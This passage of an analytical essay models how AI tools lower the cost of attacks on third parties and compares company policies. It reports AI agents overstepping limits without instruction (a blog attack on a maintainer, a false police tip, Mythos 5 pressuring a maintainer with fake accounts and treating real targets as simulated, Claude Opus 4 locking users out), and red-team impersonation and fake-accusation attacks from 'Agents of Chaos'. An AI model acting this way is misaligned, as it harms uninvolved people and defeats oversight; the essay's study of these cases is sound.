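The last figure is much lower partly because it measures something narrower. The Center counted any image of a person in underwear or swimwear, whatever the user had asked for. Fontana and colleagues counted a conversation only if the user explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok made one, and one of them checked every case their software flagged. Without comparable figures from before X's restrictions, they cannot say how much the restrictions helped. But they found that Grok's public account was still making such images weeks after X said it had stopped.

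Governments responded quickly. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, India sent X a formal notice, and French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation. The British regulator Ofcom opened a case on 12 January and can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Regulators' decisions have taken much longer. Ofcom narrowed its case in October to X's duties over illegal content and had still not issued a provisional finding (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). That month, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeated a Reuters finding that Grok kept sexualising people even when users said those people had not consented. The European Commission has not decided its case either. Vergnolle (2026), in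 *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that none of the three annual reports X has filed on the risks of its service mentions Grok. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December.

### Targets who did not answer in kind

None of these studies reports a case of someone using Grok against another person for fear that the other would do the same. The researchers were not looking for such cases, and a request to change someone's clothes does not reveal a motive. But making a fake picture of an enemy does not stop the enemy from making one too, so in the threshold model the first-strike advantage is close to zero and fear gives nobody a reason to go first.

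The choice of targets also suggests predation. In the Delft sample, 81 per cent of the people depicted looked feminine. About half were celebrities or professional content creators and 23 per cent were private individuals, although the software that assigned these roles was right only about half the time. Someone who asks for a sexualised picture of a film star is unlikely to fear that she will do the same to him. Futurism reports that by 7 January users were editing images to put women in swastika bikinis, and that one of the women was a Jewish survivor of the Holocaust.

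A small number of people caused much of the harm. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 confirmed cases to 839 users, about 4 per cent of those who had asked Grok for an image. The 170 users who made repeat requests accounted for 56 per cent of the cases, and the nine most active users accounted for a fifth.

Fear is more likely to show up in attacks between acquaintances, which seem to be getting more common elsewhere. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) examined 24,105 items from a 4chan board where people ask others to make sexual fakes. They found that most targets there are no longer celebrities, and took this as a sign that the abuse is spreading into everyday relationships. Grok's users did not have to persuade anyone to make a fake, but people on the board need someone willing to do the work, and only 23 per cent of requests got a response.

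Until 8 January, a woman whose picture Grok had altered could have used it for free to alter a picture of the man responsible in the same way. There is no sign that many did. Conger and colleagues quote one woman who wrote "Immediately delete this" and said she had not given permission. Many victims must have been repelled by the idea of retaliating in kind. Others would have had no photograph to use if the attacker's account did not show his face. Such pictures also do not hurt everyone equally, and Musk, for example, posted one of himself in a bikini as a joke.

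People on X had equal access to Grok, but not the roughly equal power to harm each other that Hobbes assumed. In the threshold model, the bully attacks peaceful people and holds back from those ready to strike. On X, he had nothing to restrain him and no attack to pre-empt. Grok is therefore good evidence of how much predation a permissive service can produce, but weak evidence about two people who are equally able and willing to hurt each other.

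Traceability did not restrain the attackers much either, even though each request appeared publicly under the name of the account that made it. Being identified deters people only if someone then acts against them, and the victims mostly didn't retaliate. X was also unlikely to act, judging by an earlier audit that Fontana and colleagues cite. When researchers reported images to X as non-consensual nudity, it removed none of them in three weeks, but it promptly removed images they reported for breach of copyright.

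The fourteenfold rise in images within days has simpler possible explanations than the spreading fear that produced a sudden jump in the earlier example of a hundred people. xAI had introduced the image-editing feature that month, and the network's owner then advertised it. Every request also showed other users what they could ask for, and imitation alone can cause a sudden wave of attacks.

### An attack that nobody may have ordered

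Grok's users had to ask it to edit an image, but in February 2026 an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself) published an attack on a man its owner had apparently never mentioned to it.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and helps decide which proposed changes to accept. An account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, proposed a small speed improvement. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, thought the proposal was clearly AI-generated and concluded that the account ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to email, files and the web. Shambaugh rejected the proposal because only human contributors could work on that task, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change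 request*.

The agent responded with a blog post that named Shambaugh and accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping", and it posted the link in the discussion of the rejected code. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's complaint that he had decided "AI agents aren't welcome contributors". This was true for that task, but the motive that the post attributed to him was damaging.

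About a week later the agent's operator, still anonymous, contacted Shambaugh, who published the statement on his blog. The operator called the agent a social experiment and denied telling it to attack Shambaugh or reading the post before it appeared. Nobody outside can check this, and an operator who regretted an attack would have good reason to blame the software. 404 Media warns that people exaggerate what such agents do on their own, and that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was plainly human.

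The owner was hard to trace because people can run OpenClaw on their own computer or a rented one, and give the agent its own accounts under an invented name, without anyone else needing to know who they are. The operator described switching between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh could see only a pseudonym, so he had nobody to retaliate against and, until the operator wrote to him, nobody to ask to stop the agent.

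Shambaugh could still answer the accusation, and his reply got a great deal of attention. In the model's terms, the attack had not disarmed him, but it did some damage. In his follow-up, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its post. That suggests a modest advantage for whichever side people read first.

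In its coverage of the story, the technology site Ars Technica then published quotations that Shambaugh had never written, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. He suspected that the reporters had asked a chatbot to collect quotes from his blog, which is set up to block AI programs, and that the chatbot had made some up when it could not access the blog.

The agent's post responded to a refusal, so it was not a pre-emptive strike, but it matters to the question of fear because it affects *p*, the chance that the other person will attack. An agent attacking without instructions is the kind of accident that Schelling's model allowed for, but the target may never believe it was an accident. Someone who reads a neighbour's agent's attack on them will probably assume that the neighbour ordered it.

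Such accidents would have to be common to start a panic. In the example of a hundred people, five attack whatever happens, and nobody else joins in until more than 10 per cent are attacking. These unprompted attacks would therefore have to more than double the number of apparent attackers before fear began to spread. If the most fearful people had a threshold of 6 per cent, two accidents would be enough.

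### A tip to the police with no informant

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, though no user had asked it to. Anthropic disclosed in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including government sites, during tests and internal work. It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

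The tip was marked as spam, so it apparently did little harm. It was still an unusual denunciation, because no person had made it. The tsar's officials and the Gestapo could question and punish a false accuser, but detectives in Philadelphia would have had no informant to question. The company could not have helped them either, because it did not yet know what its model had done.

If machines sent in many false reports, the police might ignore most reports, as Kalyvas expected armies to do in places they fully controlled. A false accusation would then do less damage, and people would have less reason to fear one. But the police would also ignore more true reports, and people with real enemies would lose a form of protection that hurts nobody innocent.

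### Agents that take a stranger's word

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how agents treat third parties. The study gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, file storage and access to Discord, a chat service. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

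In a test shortly after those two weeks, one researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash. She told it that a man named Haman Harasha was trying to harm the owner and all Jews, and asked it to warn as many people as possible. The name comes from the villain of the Book of Esther. Ash emailed its whole mailing list and other recipients, and would have posted the accusation on Moltbook if the site had not suspended its account for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, recipients were asking her about the message.

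This is the closest any of these cases comes to a pre-emptive strike by AI. The user claimed to be in danger, and the agent attacked the supposed source without checking whether the danger was real. The test shows that a claim of self-defence can be enough to get an accusation published, whether or not the user is afraid. It does not measure how often frightened people would make such a request, because the researcher was only pretending to be afraid.

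Another researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" for the chat server, a document he could secretly edit. He later added a list of banned members with invented offences such as violence. When he asked Ash to enforce the list, it acted on these false accusations and removed people from the server, including members of the research team.

Agents also accused each other. A researcher had given Ash a fictional password, then asked it to delete a message about the password. Ash wiped its own email setup in response. An agent from outside the laboratory then put Ash on a public list of "arrests" for stealing the researcher's credentials. The accusation was wrong, since she had asked for the deletion.

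The agents refused some requests. One would not send an email that appeared to come from someone else's address, even after the researcher assured it that the exercise was harmless. Another would not alter a bank account number in stored emails. An agent called Doug warned a second agent, Mira, that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to both of them, and Mira agreed to stop helping her with files. The warning was correct, but agents that pass on warnings about people could pass on slander just as easily. The exchange between Doug and Mira prompted the test with the invented enemy.

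Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents had no "stakeholder model", meaning no reliable way to represent whom they serve, whom their actions affect and what they owe to each. By default, the agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or coercively. The study shows that these failures can happen but does not measure how often. The researchers were trying to cause failures and had placed few restrictions on the agents.

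### Disarming someone through his own agent

If an agent obeys strangers, an enemy can turn it against its owner. An agent named Ash gave a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine to a researcher who was not its owner. Jarvis, an agent managing a fictional man's mailbox, refused to reveal his social security number when a researcher asked for it directly. But when asked for the emails, it sent them with the number and his bank details in them.

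In an attack that went further, a researcher changed his Discord name to match that of Ash's owner. Ash detected the impersonation in their existing channel because the account's permanent ID number had not changed. But in a new private channel, it accepted him as the owner. It then followed his instructions to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, and to give him administrative control.

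Relying on an agent to retaliate can increase the advantage of striking first, because an enemy who destroys or captures the agent disarms its user for a while. A booter's victim can still order a retaliatory attack from his phone. In the booter example, striking first reduced the harm of an attack only from 100 units to 95, which put the threshold at 0.20 when a strike cost 1. If disabling the other person's agent reduced the harm to 50, the threshold would fall to 0.02.

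How long the advantage of striking first lasts depends on how quickly the victim can replace the disabled agent. Someone who uses a large company's service can open another account in minutes and strike back, but someone who has spent weeks setting up an agent with access to his accounts and records would lose more. The remedy is an agent that reliably recognises its owner, which would be harder to disable and would not threaten anyone else.

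An agent's target may also pressure the agent itself when the owner is out of reach. Ash had published an account of its work that named six researchers without their consent. One of them objected and kept rejecting Ash's remedies as inadequate until it had deleted names from its memory and agreed to leave the server. The owner then told Ash that the server belonged to Ash and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone, so Ash stayed. Pressing an agent for a remedy therefore gives a victim little security, because an owner who disagrees can undo the remedy with one message.

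### Complaints and lawsuits written with AI

Most people who use AI against someone probably do it less dramatically, by having a chatbot write a complaint to an employer, a regulator or a court. The clearest evidence is in court records, because models sometimes invent legal precedents and judges notice. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions about these invented precedents. It lists many hundreds of cases, often involving people who had no lawyer. The database covers only filings in which a court caught an error, so it can't be used to work out how many people now litigate with AI, or how many would not have sued without it.

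AI help of this kind can serve either side of a dispute. An employee can use it to describe real mistreatment that she would have struggled to put into words, and her manager can use it to answer every point. If both have it, complaints become easier to make and to rebut. Whether people then have more reason to complain first depends on what the employer does before hearing the accused person's answer. Someone suspended on the day he is accused is in a much weaker position than someone who keeps working during the investigation.

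No published study yet measures how often people use AI against someone because they expect that person to use it against them. None of the cases above involves two people who used AI against each other in the same dispute. Employment tribunals and family courts would be good places to study this, since their files contain dated statements from both sides. A researcher could compare disputes in which one party had threatened to complain with similar disputes in which nobody had, and see whether the threatened party was more likely to file first once AI made filing easy.

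## Rules for AI systems asked to harm third parties

Any large company's AI service will help an employee write a complaint about her manager, but it should refuse if she asks it to break into his email. Many requests fall in between, such as an exaggerated complaint, a public post about his divorce, or a search for anything that might get him dismissed. The companies' policies on harm to third parties differ most in how they handle these requests.

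### What the companies tell their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude’s Constitution*, a document dated January 2026 that describes how the company wants them to behave. In it, Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won’t violate safety codes that protect others". They prefer judgment to fixed rules. When a request could hurt someone, they want Claude to weigh how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it would affect, whether those people consented, and whether the user could easily manage without Claude's help. They think causing harm directly is worse than helping someone who then causes it, just as a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar.

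Claude usually cannot check who is asking or why. Askell and Carlsmith therefore suggest imagining that 1,000 people have sent the same message, and choosing the best single reply to all of them. Claude should decline a sufficiently dangerous task even if only one sender in a million would misuse it, but it can help with a task that could do little harm even if most senders intend harm.

Treating each answer as a policy fits the threshold model, because people's fear of their neighbours depends on what the service would do for anyone. But the exercise, as Askell and Carlsmith describe it, covers only the people who might send the message and what they would do with the answer. It leaves out people who never send it but become more afraid, and perhaps more dangerous, because they know the service would comply.

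Claude must never do seven things, including helping with weapons of mass destruction, attacking power grids and producing sexual material involving children. Ordinary quarrels are unlikely to involve any of the seven, so Claude has to use its judgment in those cases. For example, Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who says he wants to kill his sister with it. They also say it should not help anyone make defamatory claims about real people.

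Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* sets more specific rules for agents. It bans tracking people without their consent, impersonating them, and using their stored passwords to get into their accounts. It also bans overwhelming servers with traffic, coordinating harassment campaigns across several platforms, and reporting people in bulk. The last two bans apply to large-scale abuse, so they don't cover a man who sends the tax office a single report about his neighbour, even though one report may be enough for his purpose.

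OpenAI (2025) tells its models, in a rulebook called the Model Spec, to follow instructions unless a request falls into a listed category. The categories include help with illegal acts, private information about people (even if it is already online), hateful content about protected groups, and political messages aimed at a particular person. In one example, the model should refuse a user who wants a letter that exploits his neighbour John's insecurities to turn John against the mayor. The rule against gratuitous abuse is weaker, because a user can override it with an explicit instruction that breaks no other rule.

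OpenAI also forbids its models to enforce the law or morality on their own initiative. If a user says a stranger is lingering outside her house, the model should tell her to call emergency services but should not contact the police itself. OpenAI's staff may report a user to the police after reviewing a case that involves an imminent threat of serious physical harm. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, but it announced no changes to the rules described here.

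The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids users to harass, bully or insult others, track people without their consent, or impersonate someone in order to deceive. Google may make exceptions, for example where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm. xAI's acceptable use policy is looser and broadly lets people use its service as they see fit if they obey the law and do not harm anyone. Grok still let users digitally undress strangers, even though the policy already banned pornographic pictures of real people.

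The two neighbours in the garden dispute might ask a service to crack a password, publish embarrassing material, write to an employer or report someone to the tax office. All four companies forbid cracking passwords, and rules on privacy and harassment would stop some embarrassing material from being published. But a truthful letter to an employer or the tax office breaks none of these rules, and a service can refuse to write a false one only if it can tell the claims are false. Current rules therefore do least to restrict private denunciation, the weapon people used in Soria and Düsseldorf.

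### How reliably models follow the rules

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied with the Spec in 72 per cent of conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. OpenAI has since released newer models. The scores cover everything from honesty to writing style, so GPT-5 Thinking's 11 per cent failure rate is not the rate at which it would help with harmful requests. The conversations were also simple and everyday, with nobody trying to trick the model and the model taking no action on the web, so the results are weak evidence of what a determined user could get an agent to do.

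*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against their makers' published guidelines and found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent between providers. Both studies used AI models as judges, which may share the blind spots of the models they assess.

Criminals have got past the rules. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment to keep it private. These were predatory strikes, and the attacker presumably did not fear the victims.

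The most detailed recent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. In July 2026 it gave several models a security exercise that required retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that AISI ran the exercise 122 times, and that in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. The other 79 runs included one such case. AISI (2026) found that in the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, though nobody came to harm.

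AISI then replayed the situation in simulation. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper also reports similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they more often said that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may disappear outside tests.

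AISI ran these tests under unusual conditions, deliberately leaving internet access on and switching off the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. Nobody had asked Mythos 5 to attack the maintainer, so the nine runs in 43 do not measure how often a model would obey a user who wanted to hurt someone. But they show that a model may have the relevant fact, recognise the harm when asked, and attack anyway. A company that wants to protect third parties therefore also needs controls outside the model, such as limits on the accounts and websites an agent can reach.

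Companies may also be slow to learn what their models have done. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. In August 2026, the company came across transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

In the threshold model, unreliable refusals make striking easier than it would be if services always followed their written rules. Suppose a service wrongly complies with one harmful request in ten. A user who makes ten attempts has about a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one through, if the outcomes are independent.

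### Five policies compared

In the earlier example, striking first spares a person 60 units of harm. The threshold is 0.75 if the person loses 45 units by striking, and 0.10 if a service does the work and the person loses 6. The table shows how five possible policies would change the conditions.

| Policy | Cost of striking | First-strike advantage | Retaliation | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
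| Obey every user | Very low | Large if the strike disarms | Cheap for everyone | Low, unless the service names its user |
| Refuse clear harm | High for crimes, low for plausible complaints | Depends on how recipients treat complaints | Harder | Little changed |
| Allow defence only | High, if defence means protection | Smaller | Victims can reply but not hit back | Better, if the service helps victims collect evidence |
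| Use only channels that name the accuser and hear the accused | Higher, because the accuser is exposed | Close to none | Easy, through the same channel | Complete |
| Let the AI decide which accusations are justified | Low for anyone who convinces it | Large if it hears one side first | Hard once it has taken a side | Unclear whether the user or the AI was responsible |

A service that obeys every user gives each neighbour a threshold of 0.10. It also makes it easy for the victim to retaliate, but this deters an attacker only if the victim can find out who attacked. In the earlier calculation, the threshold rose to 0.46 when the victim was certain to identify the attacker and retaliate. The operator could raise the threshold towards that level by putting the user's name on everything the service sends. Grok's public account came close to identifying users in this way, but its targets mostly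 did not retaliate.

When AI systems refuse clearly harmful requests, the cost of those attacks rises back to 45 units for both neighbours. The best argument for refusal is that each neighbour would then have to be much more afraid before striking, and would also have less to fear because the other faces the same refusal.

However, people will look for a strike the service still permits, such as a plausible complaint to an employer. If the accuser loses 6 units by complaining and the complaint spares her only 15, because the accused can answer it, the threshold is 0.40. If the employer suspends the accused the same day and nobody believes him afterwards, the complaint may spare her the full 60, and the threshold is 0.10 again. So this policy's effect depends partly on people the AI company does not control.

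A defence-only policy works well if defence means protection, such as securing accounts, preserving evidence and answering false accusations. Suppose this protection reduces the harm of a full-strength attack from 100 units to 60, while an opponent weakened by a first strike can still do 40. Striking first then spares a person 20 units of harm, but doing so without the service's help has a downside of 45, so fear alone never justifies it.

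If defence includes attacking anyone the user describes as a threat, the policy achieves almost nothing. People who strike pre-emptively believe they are defending themselves, and predators can claim the same. The agent Ash acted on such a claim when it spread an accusation against an invented enemy. The service would have to decide before the attack, from one side's account, whereas a court hearing a plea of self-defence can examine evidence from both sides afterwards.

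Under the fourth policy, the service would send accusations only to bodies that name the accuser to the accused and hear his side before acting. He would keep his job, his accounts and his credibility until the hearing, so accusing him first might spare her only 5 units. She loses 6 by accusing him, even with the service's help and before counting the risk of exposure. Fear alone would therefore never justify an accusation, and this policy does the most of the five to prevent pre-emptive strikes.

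This rule would do less to prevent accusations made out of spite. Free Russians under the first Romanovs denounced each other over insults, even though officials might question the accuser and the accused together. The rule would also exclude many ordinary channels, including anonymous police tip lines and most platforms' abuse-reporting forms. The service would have to know each recipient's procedures, and it would turn away many people with true complaints.

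If the AI decided which accusations were justified, people would race to reach it first, as they do with other authorities. It would receive the first accuser's story, along with documents she had chosen, while the accused might not know about the accusation. Even if the service contacted him, he would have to overcome the impression she had already made. If both neighbours used the same service, it would have to judge between two of its own customers.

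Models have already shown some inclination to act on such judgments. In tests that Anthropic reported in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes locked users out of computer systems or emailed journalists and the police when it found evidence of serious wrongdoing and its instructions encouraged it to take the initiative. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because they think that its judgment is not yet good enough and that society has no arrangements for such reports. OpenAI forbids such whistleblowing and does not suggest that the ban is temporary.

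No service can avoid judgment entirely, because refusing clear harm means deciding which harms are clear. But a user can still write an accusation herself if a model wrongly refuses to write it, whereas the accused may lose his job if the model wrongly sends one.

### Obeying the law or serving the user

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors warn against "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law whenever doing so served the people they work for. They argue that developers should design agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, especially when the agents work for governments. They also propose giving AI agents legal duties of their own, though not necessarily rights. Punishing the person behind the agent is not always enough, because that person may be hard to identify, unable to pay for the damage or too powerful to prosecute.

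In a private quarrel, a law-following agent would refuse to hack, stalk or defame anyone. This would make those attacks harder, much as a policy of refusing clear harm does, but legislatures and courts would decide what the agent refuses, instead of companies. It would not stop anyone from making a true report out of spite, since that is usually legal. The agent's conduct would also be only as good as the law it followed. For example, an agent bound by the Soviet duty to report counter-revolutionary crimes might have had to denounce its own user.

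Other writers worry more that agents will betray the people they are meant to serve. Anthony Aguirre and three colleagues argued in *AI Loyalty* (2020) that AI systems often appear to work for the user while serving the company that made them. They wanted such systems to owe users something like the loyalty that lawyers owe clients and doctors owe patients.

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) make an economic case for a limited right to let an agent operate one's account on a website. If the website can ban agents at will, users and developers will invest too little in agents, because the website could later cut them off or demand a share of the gains. If users have an unconditional right to use agents, developers will invest too little in safety, because some of the harm falls on other people. Zhang and Xu therefore propose a right that covers only certified agents. Users would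 have to authorise the agent explicitly and could withdraw that authority. The agent would have to act under the user's own identity, collect no more data than it needs and leave records that others can audit. Their simulations show how the scheme could reduce losses but do not estimate its effect in any real dispute.

The conditions on identity and records would help third parties most, because they would make an agent's actions traceable to a person. Matplotlib's maintainer could then have found out whose agent had attacked him. The condition that the agent may do only what the user could already do by hand protects third parties less than it seems to, because either neighbour can already write to the other's employer. An agent is dangerous because it can reduce the cost of doing so from 45 units to 6.

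A loyal agent can refuse some instructions. A good lawyer fights for her client but will not forge evidence or file a claim she knows to be false. An agent with similar limits might calm a quarrel by negotiating with the other side. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude, when it negotiates for someone, to be honest with the other party without representing that party's interests. If each neighbour knew that the other's agent would not lie, they would have more reason to believe its offer of peace, although the agent's owner might still have deceived the agent.

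Frightened people especially need an AI service they can trust. A woman who suspects that the service might report her will not tell it that she has thought about hurting her neighbour, so it cannot suggest something safer.

### Who loses when a service refuses

Refusal can hurt people who have good reason to act against someone. Suppose a woman asks an AI service where her violent former husband now lives. She may want to avoid his street, but a man hunting for his former wife could send the same message, pretending to be the victim. If 990 of 1,000 senders are in danger and ten are stalkers, refusing denies useful information to 990 people to protect the stalkers' ten targets from serious violence. OpenAI's privacy rule requires refusing all 1,000 requests.

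The usual reply is that the service can help her in ways that endanger nobody, such as recording his threats, securing her phone and applying for a court order. That is enough for many people, but a court may need his address to deliver the order, and then she has to find it another way. Askell and Carlsmith accept that refusing has real downsides and tell Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

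Whistleblowers need a different exception. The current rules of all the companies discussed here let a nurse with evidence of fraud get help with her documents and her letter to the regulator. But a policy of always naming the accuser would expose her to dismissal. In the threshold model, giving the accused a hearing before anyone punishes him removes the advantage of accusing first, even if he never learns who complained. A service could therefore send confidential reports to bodies that investigate before they act. Confidentiality would also protect spiteful accusers, so those bodies would need to know who the accuser was and be able to penalise proven lies.

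A third group is people who cannot afford lawyers. Suppose a strike costs a rich man 10 units, because he already employs lawyers and investigators, and costs his poorer neighbour 45. His threshold for striking first is 0.17 and hers is 0.75. An AI service that refuses to attack anyone preserves this inequality. A service that obeys everyone would lower her threshold to 0.10, but it would make her dangerous too. She would gain more from a service that helped her answer his claims, because his attacks would then do her less harm.

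If an AI service hid its users' identities, retaliation could become too unlikely to deter anyone, even if everyone were equally armed. Some people would defend equal arms on the ground that fear of retaliation kept the peace in evenly divided Greek villages, but those villagers usually knew who had denounced whom.

### Models that refuse nothing

Companies cannot make every AI model refuse. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025, and many other developers publish theirs. The developer cannot withdraw the copies, see what people do with them or stop someone from altering one so that it refuses nothing. Writing a damaging letter to someone's employer does not require the most capable model. Open-weight models also help defenders. According to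 a Constellation Research headline, Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, used the Chinese model GLM 5.2 to defend itself against an attack by AI agents.

When one AI service refuses to harm third parties, it can make even people with access to an unrestricted service less likely to strike, because they have less reason to fear that others will. Suppose a woman would lose 15 units by using the unrestricted service to strike her neighbour, but would avoid losing 60 if he was otherwise going to strike her. She strikes if she thinks the chance of that is above 0.25. If the large companies' services also obey everyone, and she puts the chance at 0.40, she strikes. If those services refuse and the chance falls to 0.10, she holds back, although she could still strike as easily as before.

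Refusal by the large companies fails if all the hostile users move to the unrestricted service. The chance of being struck then stays at 0.40, and she has reason to follow them. If only some of them move, the chance is lower, and it passes 0.25 only when more than half do. Refusal can therefore prevent fear from spreading even if nearly half of the people it blocks find another way to attack.

Nobody has measured how many people would move from the large companies' AI services to unrestricted ones. Few vDOS customers switched to Bitcoin when they could no longer use PayPal, so a little inconvenience may stop many people. But someone who hates a neighbour may be more persistent than a teenager who wants to win a game, and using an unrestricted service may be easier than buying Bitcoin was. Those who move escape the large companies' monitoring, so their victims may find it harder to identify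 them.

News reports about unrestricted models could also convince her that most hostile people use them. She might then still put the chance at 0.40 when the true figure is 0.10.

Employers, websites and police forces can reduce the danger whichever model people use. If they heard from the accused before acting, a user considering a first strike would gain less from it. Cutting her advantage from 60 units to 30 would raise her threshold for striking to 0.50, and she would then hold back even if every hostile user had moved.
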